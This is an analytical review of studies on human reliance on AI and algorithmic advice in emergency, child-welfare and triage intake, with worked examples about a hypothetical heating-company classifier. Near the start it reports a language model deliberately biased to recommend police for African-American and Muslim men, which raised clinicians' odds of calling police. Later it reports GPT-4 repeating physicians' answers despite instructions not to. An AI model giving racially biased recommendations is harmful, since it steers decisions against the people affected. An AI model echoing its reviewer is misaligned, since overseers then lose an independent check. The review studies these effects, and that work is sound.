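In one of the few such experiments, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had biased towards suggesting police for African-American or Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks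 you should call for police help") or a flag marking the call as a risk of violence.

Participants without AI advice showed no significant racial or religious bias. Biased recommendations raised the odds that clinicians would call the police by 54% for African-American men and 49% for Muslim men, with similar increases among non-experts. Biased flags produced no significant disparity in either group.

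Flags also made unbiased advice less influential. A recommendation from the unbiased model to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians called them by 2.74, while a flag from the same model multiplied the odds by only 1.57. Among non-experts, a recommendation multiplied the odds by 2.87 and a flag by 1.18, though the flag result is compatible with no effect. Adam and colleagues analysed how often participants called the police, not whether they were right to, so the experiment can't show whether flags improved decisions overall.

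The heating company could replace "Send to emergency queue" with "Mentions headaches". This would leave the clerk to decide what the headaches mean.

### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

In an earlier trial, Qazi and colleagues found that planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. They tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average from three other language models, all from different families.

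The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the loss in the earlier trial, but the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and made different comparisons.

According to its registration, which Syfrah reproduces, the trial was meant to test whether the cues would reduce acceptance of incorrect recommendations, but the 7.6-point gain covers all six cases, including three with sound advice. If the cues made no difference in those three, the gain in the three cases with incorrect advice was about 15 points. That gain was larger if red and amber lights also discouraged physicians from accepting some sound advice, and smaller if green lights encouraged them to accept it.

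The trial also can't show how much each cue contributed. The traffic light probably had most of the effect, because it can indicate which recommendation is wrong, while a benchmark figure is the same for every case. The light amounts to a second opinion from three more models, so it is useful only if they don't share the first model's mistakes. They had a good chance of spotting errors that researchers had inserted on purpose. Naturally occurring errors may be harder to spot, since models often share them, as Srirag and colleagues found.

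An accuracy figure can also mislead. The heating company could truthfully tell its clerks that the classifier is 95% accurate, but clerks who review flagged cases need to know that only 15% of its flags are right, compared with 99.8% of its clearances.

### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think about a case before they can adopt the software's answer. Medicine has long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to do this. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions in an experiment with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In the first version, participants chose an answer and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third,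 they had to click a button to see it. The AI was simulated and identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
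| Meals where the AI was right (calculated from the rows above) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that participants followed from 64% to 48%. They still did much worse on the meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. They also seem to have lost about 5 points on the meals where the AI was right. That figure is a rough calculation from rounded averages, but Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also describe the experiment as showing less reliance on correct suggestions.

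Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the suggestion was wrong and lowered it by 5 when the suggestion was right, so it increases the number of right answers only if the software is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the same rates applied to clerks reading all the heating company's cleared messages, forcing would recover about 3 of the 15 missed emergencies each week and cause about 470 needless escalations. The harm would outweigh the benefit even if a missed emergency were 19 times as bad as a needless call-out. Clerks reading plain messages about boilers would probably make fewer mistakes than volunteers estimating carbohydrates, but even a small loss on right outputs matters when nearly all outputs are right.

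The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to a simple delay. A 30-second delay on each of 580 flagged cases a week would take up nearly five hours of clerks' time, unless they could do something useful while they waited.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than the ones that showed suggestions immediately. People who liked and trusted a system more also tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. If the heating company lets its clerks vote on which screen to use, the clerks may choose the one that helps them catch the fewest errors.

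Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the benefit depended on "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing improved success at finding the right ingredient by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% for people high in the trait and from 9% to 26% for the rest. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, people high in the trait improved from 2% to 11%, while the others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that people high in this trait also gain more from seeing explanations without a recommendation. Forcing could therefore widen the differences between clerks.

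### Deciding before or after the software

Deciding first is the most popular form of forcing, and researchers have studied it in more detail. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness testimony. A fictitious AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, agreeing with the testimony in two cases and contradicting it in the third.

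In the third case, 66% of the participants who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. The pattern reversed in the two cases where the AI was right, with 35% of those who judged first getting both right, compared with 63% of those who judged afterwards.

The participants who had judged first then saw the AI's rating and could respond to it. In the third case, the number with the right answer fell from 49 of 74 to 32, or 43%. They were no longer significantly more accurate than the people who had seen the wrong rating before giving any opinion, 34% of whom gave the right answer in response. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating outright. Another 67 must have chosen "medium", the one remaining option. A clerk could compromise with the software in the same way by putting an emergency in the middle queue.

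Physicians also sometimes abandon correct answers when a language model gives a wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions unaided and with a model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with help, but when they had been right unaided and the model was wrong, they kept their answer only 64.6% of the time.

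An early opinion can also make people reject good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 disagreements between the AI and 27 participants. Participants switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they were most confident. The relationship held after controlling for whether the AI was right. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists doing mental health triage were more likely to trust and accept an AI recommendation if it matched their own judgement. A clerk who has already chosen "sales" might therefore dismiss a correct emergency flag.

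Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether 70 American physicians did better when they saw an AI's analysis before or after writing their own. Each had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who wrote their own first scored 75% before they saw the AI's and 82% afterwards. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

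This is less surprising than it looks, because the AI alone scored 87%. When software is that much better than unaided physicians, giving it more influence will usually raise their scores. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show which order gives more protection against a wrong recommendation. Even so, the physicians who decided first scored lower on diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases after consulting the AI.

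Those physicians also received less independent advice, because they had pasted their own answers into the system along with the case and the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% of the time when the AI went first. Telling the AI to disregard the physician's answers did not always prevent this. If the heating company asks clerks to decide first, its software should classify the message before it receives the clerk's opinion.

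Physicians who decided first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who began with the AI's analysis, a difference that could be due to chance. At an intake desk, where someone may read a message in half a minute, recording an opinion twice would probably add proportionately more time.

### Explanations that are easy to check

The participants who followed 64% of the wrong suggestions about meals were shown explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people ignore explanations when checking one takes as much effort as doing the task. For example, if a program explains its answer to a reading-comprehension question, a person has to read the passage to check the explanation.

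They tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants, who had to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI. They used mazes because following a marked route is much easier than finding one. Explanations did not change overreliance in easy mazes but reduced it in harder ones. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. Overreliance also fell when the researchers paid more for right answers.

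Explanations that make checking easy should have an advantage over delays and warnings, because they help a person confirm a right output as well as reject a wrong one. But the maze studies concentrated on wrong outputs, and they used a task where anyone can verify the answer, while nobody can verify from a message alone whether a family is breathing carbon monoxide.

For intake, the benefit of an explanation is likely to depend on whether the classifier flagged or cleared the case. If it flags a 20-minute call because of one remark about headaches, a link to that moment in the recording saves the clerk from listening to the rest. If it clears the call because the customer asked for a price, a link to that request is accurate but doesn't show whether the customer also mentioned headaches. The clerk still has to listen to the whole call to find out. Explanations are therefore likely to help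 clerks dismiss false alarms more than find missed emergencies.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes a related objection, that cognitive forcing designs still explain only the machine's own choice. A screen that met this objection would list the evidence for each queue, showing the clerk the request for a price beside "sales" and the headaches beside "emergency". This would still depend on the software detecting the headaches.

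Leaving out part of an explanation is another way to make people engage with it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. The partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. Participants in both tasks could work out the missing part themselves, but a clerk may not be able to if the missing part is what the customer said.

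### Questions and written reasons

Many organisations require staff to write a reason when they override software, which makes agreeing with it easier. Requiring a reason for agreement as well would remove that advantage, but staff could soon start pasting the same sentence into every file.

A similar experiment, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), used questions instead of written reasons. The 214 participants did writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step in the plan changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

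The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Asking both kinds of question brought no clear benefit and may have been worse. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so their preferences were again a poor guide to what worked. Participants may also have rejected more good drafts, since a reduction in overreliance doesn't rule this out.

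Ghosh and colleagues also credit Buçinca and colleagues with showing that people overrely less if they have to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. None of the three forcing designs in the meal experiment asked people to do that, so the experiment isn't evidence for requiring written reasons. For the boiler message, a question about assumptions might be "What would have to be true for this to wait until Monday?" One answer is that nobody in the house is ill. We don't know whether clerks would still think about the question after answering it two hundred times.

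### Rare emergencies and planted test cases

Only 1 in 628 of the heating company's cleared messages is urgent. Research on visual search suggests that people are bad at finding such rare cases even without misleading software. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a target among other objects in pictures. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did.

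In a later series of experiments, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues explained the effect as a change of threshold. People who seldom found a target could still tell targets from other objects, but needed more evidence before reporting one. Several attempts to correct this failed, but interrupting the search with short periods of practice worked. During the practice, targets were common and people learned at once whether they were right.

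Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener that the weapon was a test. The heating company could mix invented emergencies into the cleared messages that a clerk audits. In a sample of 300, the clerk would see a real emergency about every other week. Adding 15 invented ones would raise the share of urgent messages to about 1 in 20. The system would reveal each test as soon as the clerk decided, before anyone sent an engineer.

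Planted cases also measure how well the clerk catches errors, which ordinary records can't. A clerk who finds 18 of 20 planted cases has an estimated sensitivity of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the company would need to combine several weeks of results for a more precise estimate.

If planted cases work by lowering the clerk's threshold for escalating a message, the clerk will catch more emergencies but also escalate more routine messages, without necessarily getting better at telling them apart. The company also has to write convincing test messages. If every planted message contains the word "headache", clerks will learn to look for that word and keep missing messages that say "dizzy". The laboratory experiments used pictures, so their miss rates don't carry over to text or telephone calls.

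### Second reviewers

In a normal week, the heating company's clerk dismisses 454 flagged cases, of which 8.5 on average are real emergencies. Suppose a second clerk rereads those cases, is also right 90% of the time, and makes independent mistakes. The second clerk would recover between seven and eight of the emergencies and reinstate about 45 false alarms. At 19 to 1, the second reading is worthwhile even if it takes a lot of staff time. However, it would not catch the 15 emergencies among the cleared messages, because the second clerk rereads only flagged cases.

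The result depends on the two reviewers judging independently, and a second clerk who can see that a colleague has dismissed a case may be inclined to agree. The best evidence of this problem in the experiments above comes from software: when Everett and colleagues used GPT-4 as a second reviewer, it repeated much of what the physician had written. People might do better or worse, but either way the first decision should be hidden until the second reviewer has made one.

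A colleague can also talk someone out of a correct decision. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation designed to test this. Clinicians reviewed patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and received AI recommendations that were sometimes unsafe. The researchers measured whether the clinicians rejected the unsafe recommendations or asked a senior colleague for help, and whether another person could sway them from their initial decision. A test at the heating company would need both measures, because a second reviewer who catches some emergencies the first clerk missed may also persuade that clerk to dismiss others.

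### Time pressure and workload

Most experiments on remedies give participants enough time to use them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) varied time pressure for pathology experts, who made an estimate, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then revise their estimate. On average, they gave the recommendation about as much weight as their own first estimate. Under time pressure, the recommendation influenced their answers more.

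This result supports limiting reviewers' workload, although the experiment varied time pressure, not the number of cases per shift. More time should weaken the influence of both correct and incorrect recommendations, so the benefit depends on whether reviewers use the time to examine the case.

Other remedies also use up the clerk's review time. If a clerk spends two minutes on each of 580 flagged cases a week, review takes a little over 19 hours. Adding a 30-second wait to each case raises this to about 24 hours. If the company adds the wait without adding hours, the clerk will have only 90 seconds to read and judge each message.

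## Trials and natural experiments with working intake staff

Five studies have followed staff in real services as they answered emergency calls, handled reports of child abuse or triaged hospital patients. Unlike participants in most of the experiments described so far, these staff had other cases waiting, and their mistakes could harm people. On the whole they did not simply follow the software's suggestions, and in one study they would have recognised more emergencies if they had.

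### Alerts about cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from a caller's description before telling the caller to begin chest compressions. In Copenhagen, nurses and paramedics answer these calls while a program recalculates the probability of a cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the program's warnings helped. Whenever the probability passed a threshold, the trial randomly showed the dispatcher either a conspicuous alert on the main screen or nothing.

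Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The alerts also barely sped up recognition, which came on average 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one would have appeared. In 22 calls, the dispatcher failed to recognise the arrest even though a correct alert was on the screen.

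The alerts may still have helped. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better. Dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 points. The trial is therefore compatible with no benefit, but also with alerts recovering about 70% of the arrests that dispatchers would otherwise have missed. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, which was more than the alerts could have achieved.

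The program found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did. Blomberg and colleagues compared them on all 169,049 calls the program processed, 1,110 of which involved a cardiac arrest.

| | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 55.8% | 17.8% |

More than four in five alerts were false, about the same proportion as among the heating company's flagged cases. It is plausible that dispatchers who had seen many false alerts stopped paying attention to them, but the trial could not test this because it did not vary the rate of false alerts. Timing may also have mattered. The alert appeared about 1.4 minutes into the call on average, and dispatchers typically recognised the arrest at about 1.7 minutes, so many were probably already asking whether the patient was breathing.

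It may have been reasonable for dispatchers to ignore the alerts. If they had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on full emergency responses to patients who were not in cardiac arrest, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. This would have raised the number of ambulances travelling with lights and sirens by 2.7%, which a service might accept when a patient can die within minutes. But a dispatcher deals with one call at a time and sees mostly false alerts, so the service has to decide whether recognising more arrests justifies the extra responses, and tell its dispatchers.

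The main comparison covers only correct alerts. After assigning 5,242 calls at random, the researchers excluded 4,588, mostly because nobody had suffered a cardiac arrest. The comparison therefore measures underreliance and can't show whether false alerts led dispatchers to send ambulances needlessly. Overloaded servers also kept the program from processing a quarter of all calls. Blomberg and colleagues add that dispatchers may have learned from earlier alerts and done better on calls without one, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

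Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests but about 90% of those the program detected. This suggests that dispatchers and the program made correlated errors, missing many of the same calls.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect or abuse to the county's hotline, a screener decides whether the county should investigate. The tool uses the county's records on the family, such as earlier reports, criminal justice contacts and use of public services, to produce a score from 1 to 20. In its first version, the score reflected the chance that a court would remove a child from home or that someone would report the child again. If a child's score for removal was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and only a supervisor could waive it.

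A software fault made some database queries return zero for families that had a history, so the screen often showed a score that differed, usually slightly, from the one the model should have produced. Researchers could not ethically have shown screeners wrong scores on purpose, but the fault created a natural experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from correct data and examined what screeners had done. They excluded reports that the county had to investigate by law, and their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

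| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All shown as mandatory | 66% |
| Wrongly shown as mandatory | 57% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Shown a score of 11–15 that was right or too high | around 30% |

The screeners used the tool. Among reports whose corrected scores warranted a "mandatory" label, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. But the screeners and their supervisors did not follow it blindly, and left a third of the "mandatory" cases uninvestigated. The screeners were also good at noticing scores that were too low. When the corrected score was high enough for the "mandatory" label, the county investigated at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed.

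The later investigations suggest that the screeners were right. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11–15, the county offered services to the family in more than half of those with an understated score, compared with 15% of the rest. Investigators never see the score, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' research review, *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), so this check is fairly independent of the tool.

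Less reassuringly, 57% of the families with an unwarranted "mandatory" label still faced an investigation. Some would have faced one anyway, because the county investigated about 45% of all reports in the analysis and these families may have had other worrying features. The data can't show how many investigations the label caused.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied the same tool over a later, longer period and controlled for many characteristics of each report. At a given displayed score, screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to recommend investigation if that score was too low, but only 4 points less likely if it was too high. They may find it easier to notice a danger the score missed than to establish that there is none. They may also prefer an unnecessary investigation to missing a child in danger.

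In both studies, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model would have produced with correct data, which does not necessarily mean it was wrong about the child. Screeners may also have been right to disagree with some accurately calculated scores, but neither analysis can identify those cases.

### How the screeners caught the errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners succeeded mainly because they could still open the county's original records. The fault changed the inputs to the score but not the records, so a screener could see a family's history even when the tool had counted it as zero. The screener had also heard the caller's allegation, which was another reason to question a low score. The heating company's clerk would have no such protection if the clerk and the classifier used the same garbled transcript.

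This explanation fits the facts, but nobody tested it by comparing screeners who had the records with those who did not. De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest that showing only a score helped. A list of reasons might have revealed the fault, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records.

They also wondered whether experience mattered, since the screeners in their study had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova examined this by comparing 11 senior screeners, who had worked before and after the tool's introduction, with 16 junior screeners who had started afterwards and 49 temporary staff. Junior screeners followed the score somewhat more closely. Each additional point raised their chance of recommending investigation by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners handling similar reports.

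Yet junior screeners were no worse at correcting scores that were too low. Outside the "mandatory" cases, an understated score raised the chance of investigation by 14 points among senior screeners, 15 among junior screeners and 14 among temporary staff. This is encouraging for organisations with high staff turnover, but it isn't conclusive, because supervisors sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners and the groups were too small to rule out a difference of a few points.

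The screeners corrected many individual cases without discovering that the software was broken. The fault lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the tool was introduced. Someone who compared scores with the results of investigations might have noticed earlier that many families with moderate scores needed services. The software itself therefore needs to be checked, even when staff make good decisions about individual cases.

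The county has since changed its rules. Under the rules the Department of Human Services described in 2024, if a household with a child under 16 scores 18 to 20, the software shows a "high-risk protocol" message instead of a number and preselects an investigation. If a household where every child is at least seven scores 1 to 12, the software shows a "low-risk protocol" message and preselects the option not to investigate. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do, although some screeners have told researchers they feel pressure to follow the tool.

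The earlier results may not hold under these rules. The fault mostly made scores too low, and in the years that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, a low score came with no recommendation to close the case. If the same fault occurred now, some families with a serious history would be labeled "low-risk", and their cases would not be investigated unless someone overrode the default. The screeners might still catch these errors, but the study did not test them under such a default.

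### The Colorado trial

The Allegheny studies show how staff reacted to scores, but they can't establish whether children were safer as a result. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) addressed that question with a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. The paper has been revised several times, and the figures here come from the February 2026 version.

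In this county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and they investigate about 30% of them. For a random half of households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a court was to remove the child from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The score was based on the family's past contact with social services but not the new allegation, which only the team knew. Managers encouraged but did not require the teams to consult the score, and the teams mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

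Grimon and Mills then checked the children's hospital records statewide. Children whose teams could see a score had 21% fewer later admissions for injuries (about 13 per 100 children instead of about 17). Taken alone, that result falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068) and is compatible with anything from a reduction of more than 40% to a very small increase.

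The researchers' preferred measure combines six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect, including injuries, emergency admissions and exposure to drugs. This "harm index" fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). All six components fell, which makes a chance result less likely, but they overlap, so they aren't six separate confirmations. Grimon and Mills named the components before the trial but not the formula for combining them. A simpler count of the relevant visits fell by 13%, with a p-value of 0.100.

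Another comparison supports the result. A technical problem made the score unavailable for 11% of the children whose teams should have had it, and these children fared about the same as the control group. The trial provides good but not overwhelming evidence that access to the score reduced harm.

### Better choices without following the score

More investigations of high-scoring children do not explain the result, because neither the total number of investigations nor the rate among these children changed noticeably. One reason for the lack of change may be that the county already knew many of these families. It had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the previous year, and another visit might have achieved little.

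Teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores when they could see the score. The children they decided not to investigate later had less serious hospital records if the team had seen a score. When teams decided to investigate, investigators found an injury in about 11% of children if the team had seen a score, compared with 6% if it had not. Investigators did not normally see the score, so this difference probably came from the teams' choices.

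The teams' notes may help explain how this happened. When a score was available, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to include words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. For example, if a family scores 18 because of several reports made years ago, the team can see at once that the history is serious and spend its time asking whether the new allegation is different.

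Almost all the benefits occurred in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. This also fits the explanation. Random assignment makes it likely that access to the score caused the changes in the notes, but the trial did not separately test whether those changes led to fewer injuries. The effect might also have come from a general reminder to think about family history, with the number itself making little difference.

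Grimon and Mills state in their abstract that people working with the algorithm would outperform automatic decisions. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence for giving people the score. The county could not legally let the software decide, so Grimon and Mills used assumptions favourable to the software to estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under realistic assumptions about the benefit of an investigation, the teams with a score did slightly better than this hypothetical policy, but the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

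Once the teams had the score, a rule requiring investigations at high scores would probably have added little. Children who scored 20 but were not investigated went on to have much worse hospital records than average when the teams did not have the score, but close to average records when they did. With the score, the teams had apparently found most of the children in greatest danger without a rule.

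### The Northampton trial

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors used a risk score alongside the usual case records to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

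| | Colorado | Northampton |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the score | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny |
| Response to high scores | No more investigations than before | More foster-care placements and services |
| Main evidence of benefit | Fewer hospital visits linked to harm | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |

The two trials support different accounts of how a score helps. In Northampton, the score led staff to direct more help to the children it ranked highest. In Colorado, it improved the teams' choices without changing how often they investigated high-scoring children. Judging the trials by how closely staff followed the score would have made the Colorado one look like a failure.

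The difference may come from the type of decision. An extra investigation of a family the county visited last year may achieve little, while an extra service for a family already under investigation may achieve a lot. This is only a guess, because the trials also differed in staff, procedures and software.

Hospital records are more convincing than later reports of maltreatment because they come from outside the child-protection system. Reports depend on who sees the child and decides to call, and a child in foster care no longer lives with the people the earlier caller was worried about. Some of the fall in reports in Northampton could therefore be a direct result of the additional placements. In Colorado, hospital visits improved but later reports fell by only 5%, which could be chance, so relying on either measure alone could be misleading.

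### Scores and racial disparities

The child protection trials found no sign that scores passed bias on to staff, and Baron and colleagues report no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. Many people fear such an effect because the records behind a score may reflect past discrimination. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people did adopt the preferences of biased software.

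In Colorado, teams without a score investigated Black children with below-median risk much more often than other children with similar risk. With a score, they investigated both groups at similar rates. Seeing a low score may have led the teams to compare these children with other low-risk children. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines the same question in Allegheny County. According to the county's summary of a 2023 version, the gap in investigation rates between Black and white families shrank from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8 among the highest-risk reports. The comparison used reports outside the tool's scope to allow for other changes over time. An independent analysis would be valuable, because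 Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan lead a research programme on such tools and the county is defending its own policy.

### Triage in three emergency departments

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor et al., 2025) is the largest of the five studies but has the weakest design. It covered 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system, in the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department introduced a triage program.

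According to *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), the program uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and existing illnesses to predict three outcomes: intensive care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission. It converts these predictions into a recommended triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a written explanation, and can choose a different level.

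After the program began, the share of patients at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at the middle level fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. Patients at the least urgent levels can often go to a fast-track area, while those at the middle level tend to wait longest. The median visit shortened by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292. Taylor and colleagues attributed 15.6 of those minutes to the program after adjusting for other factors.

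Moving patients to less urgent levels is an improvement only if they really are less urgent. According to *What if AI ran ER triage?*, a news article about the study, nurses also became more attentive to patients who needed admission, surgery or intensive care, so the departments are less likely to have become faster just by under-triaging people.

A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of this the program caused. The departments introduced it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, which makes it less likely that a single event explains the results. But staffing, procedures or the mix of patients could also have changed, and Levin and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical adjustment may not have removed all of these influences.

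The departments handled 9.6% more visits after introducing the program, and Levin and colleagues credit it with creating the capacity for them. But in their own model of a crowded department, shortening visits by 5% makes room for about 5% more patients. The program could therefore account for only about half of the increase, even if it caused the full 15.6-minute reduction in visit length.

The study also compared nurses who agreed with the program often with nurses who agreed less. Nobody assigned them to agree, so better results in the first group would not show that agreeing improved their work. Those nurses may have been more skilled, and a skilled nurse will often agree with an accurate program because both are right. A better test would randomly vary whether nurses see the recommendation, as the Copenhagen trial did with alerts.

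Several of the people who evaluated the program stand to gain from its success. Johns Hopkins University developed the technology, and Radiometer, a medical company owned by Danaher, sells it under licence. Levin and Hinson, who worked on both studies, are entitled to royalties and work for Danaher Diagnostics, another subsidiary. Taylor and a co-author report research funding from a third subsidiary. Danaher also paid for the 2026 follow-up.

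Those ties are a reason to look closely at choices that affect the size of the benefit, though they don't make the findings false. The follow-up study estimates that the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most of their costs are fixed, and by $0.9 million if every extra visit costs as much as the average one. Both estimates assume that the program caused the additional visits.

### What the successes have in common

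Four features recur in explanations of why staff worked well with these tools, but most of the evidence for them comes from looking back at a success and asking what might have caused it.

| Feature | Studies where staff had it | Evidence that it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Information independent of the score | Allegheny, Colorado, Northampton | Inferred from how staff behaved |
| Freedom to disagree | All five | Inferred, and compared with simulated automatic decisions in Colorado |
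| Group discussion | Colorado | Compared across team sizes, with no clear effect on harm |
| Experience from before the tool | Allegheny, for some staff | Compared across staff, with no clear effect on correcting wrong scores |

The case for independent information is the most persuasive. In Allegheny County, the screeners had correct records when the score was wrong. In Colorado, the score summarised a family's past while the team considered the new allegation, and the county had designed the tool partly to preserve that division of labour. In Copenhagen, where alerts made little difference, the program analysed the same conversation the dispatcher heard, so an alert gave the dispatcher a second assessment but no new facts.

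The studies differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive. An Allegheny screener spent 25 to 35 minutes on a call and its report, and a Colorado team met the next weekday morning, but a Copenhagen dispatcher had to act while the caller was still on the line. The child-protection staff may have used the software better because they had more time. In the experiment with pathology experts, time pressure made recommendations more influential. This suggests that time matters, but it doesn't explain why hurried dispatchers ignored correct alerts.

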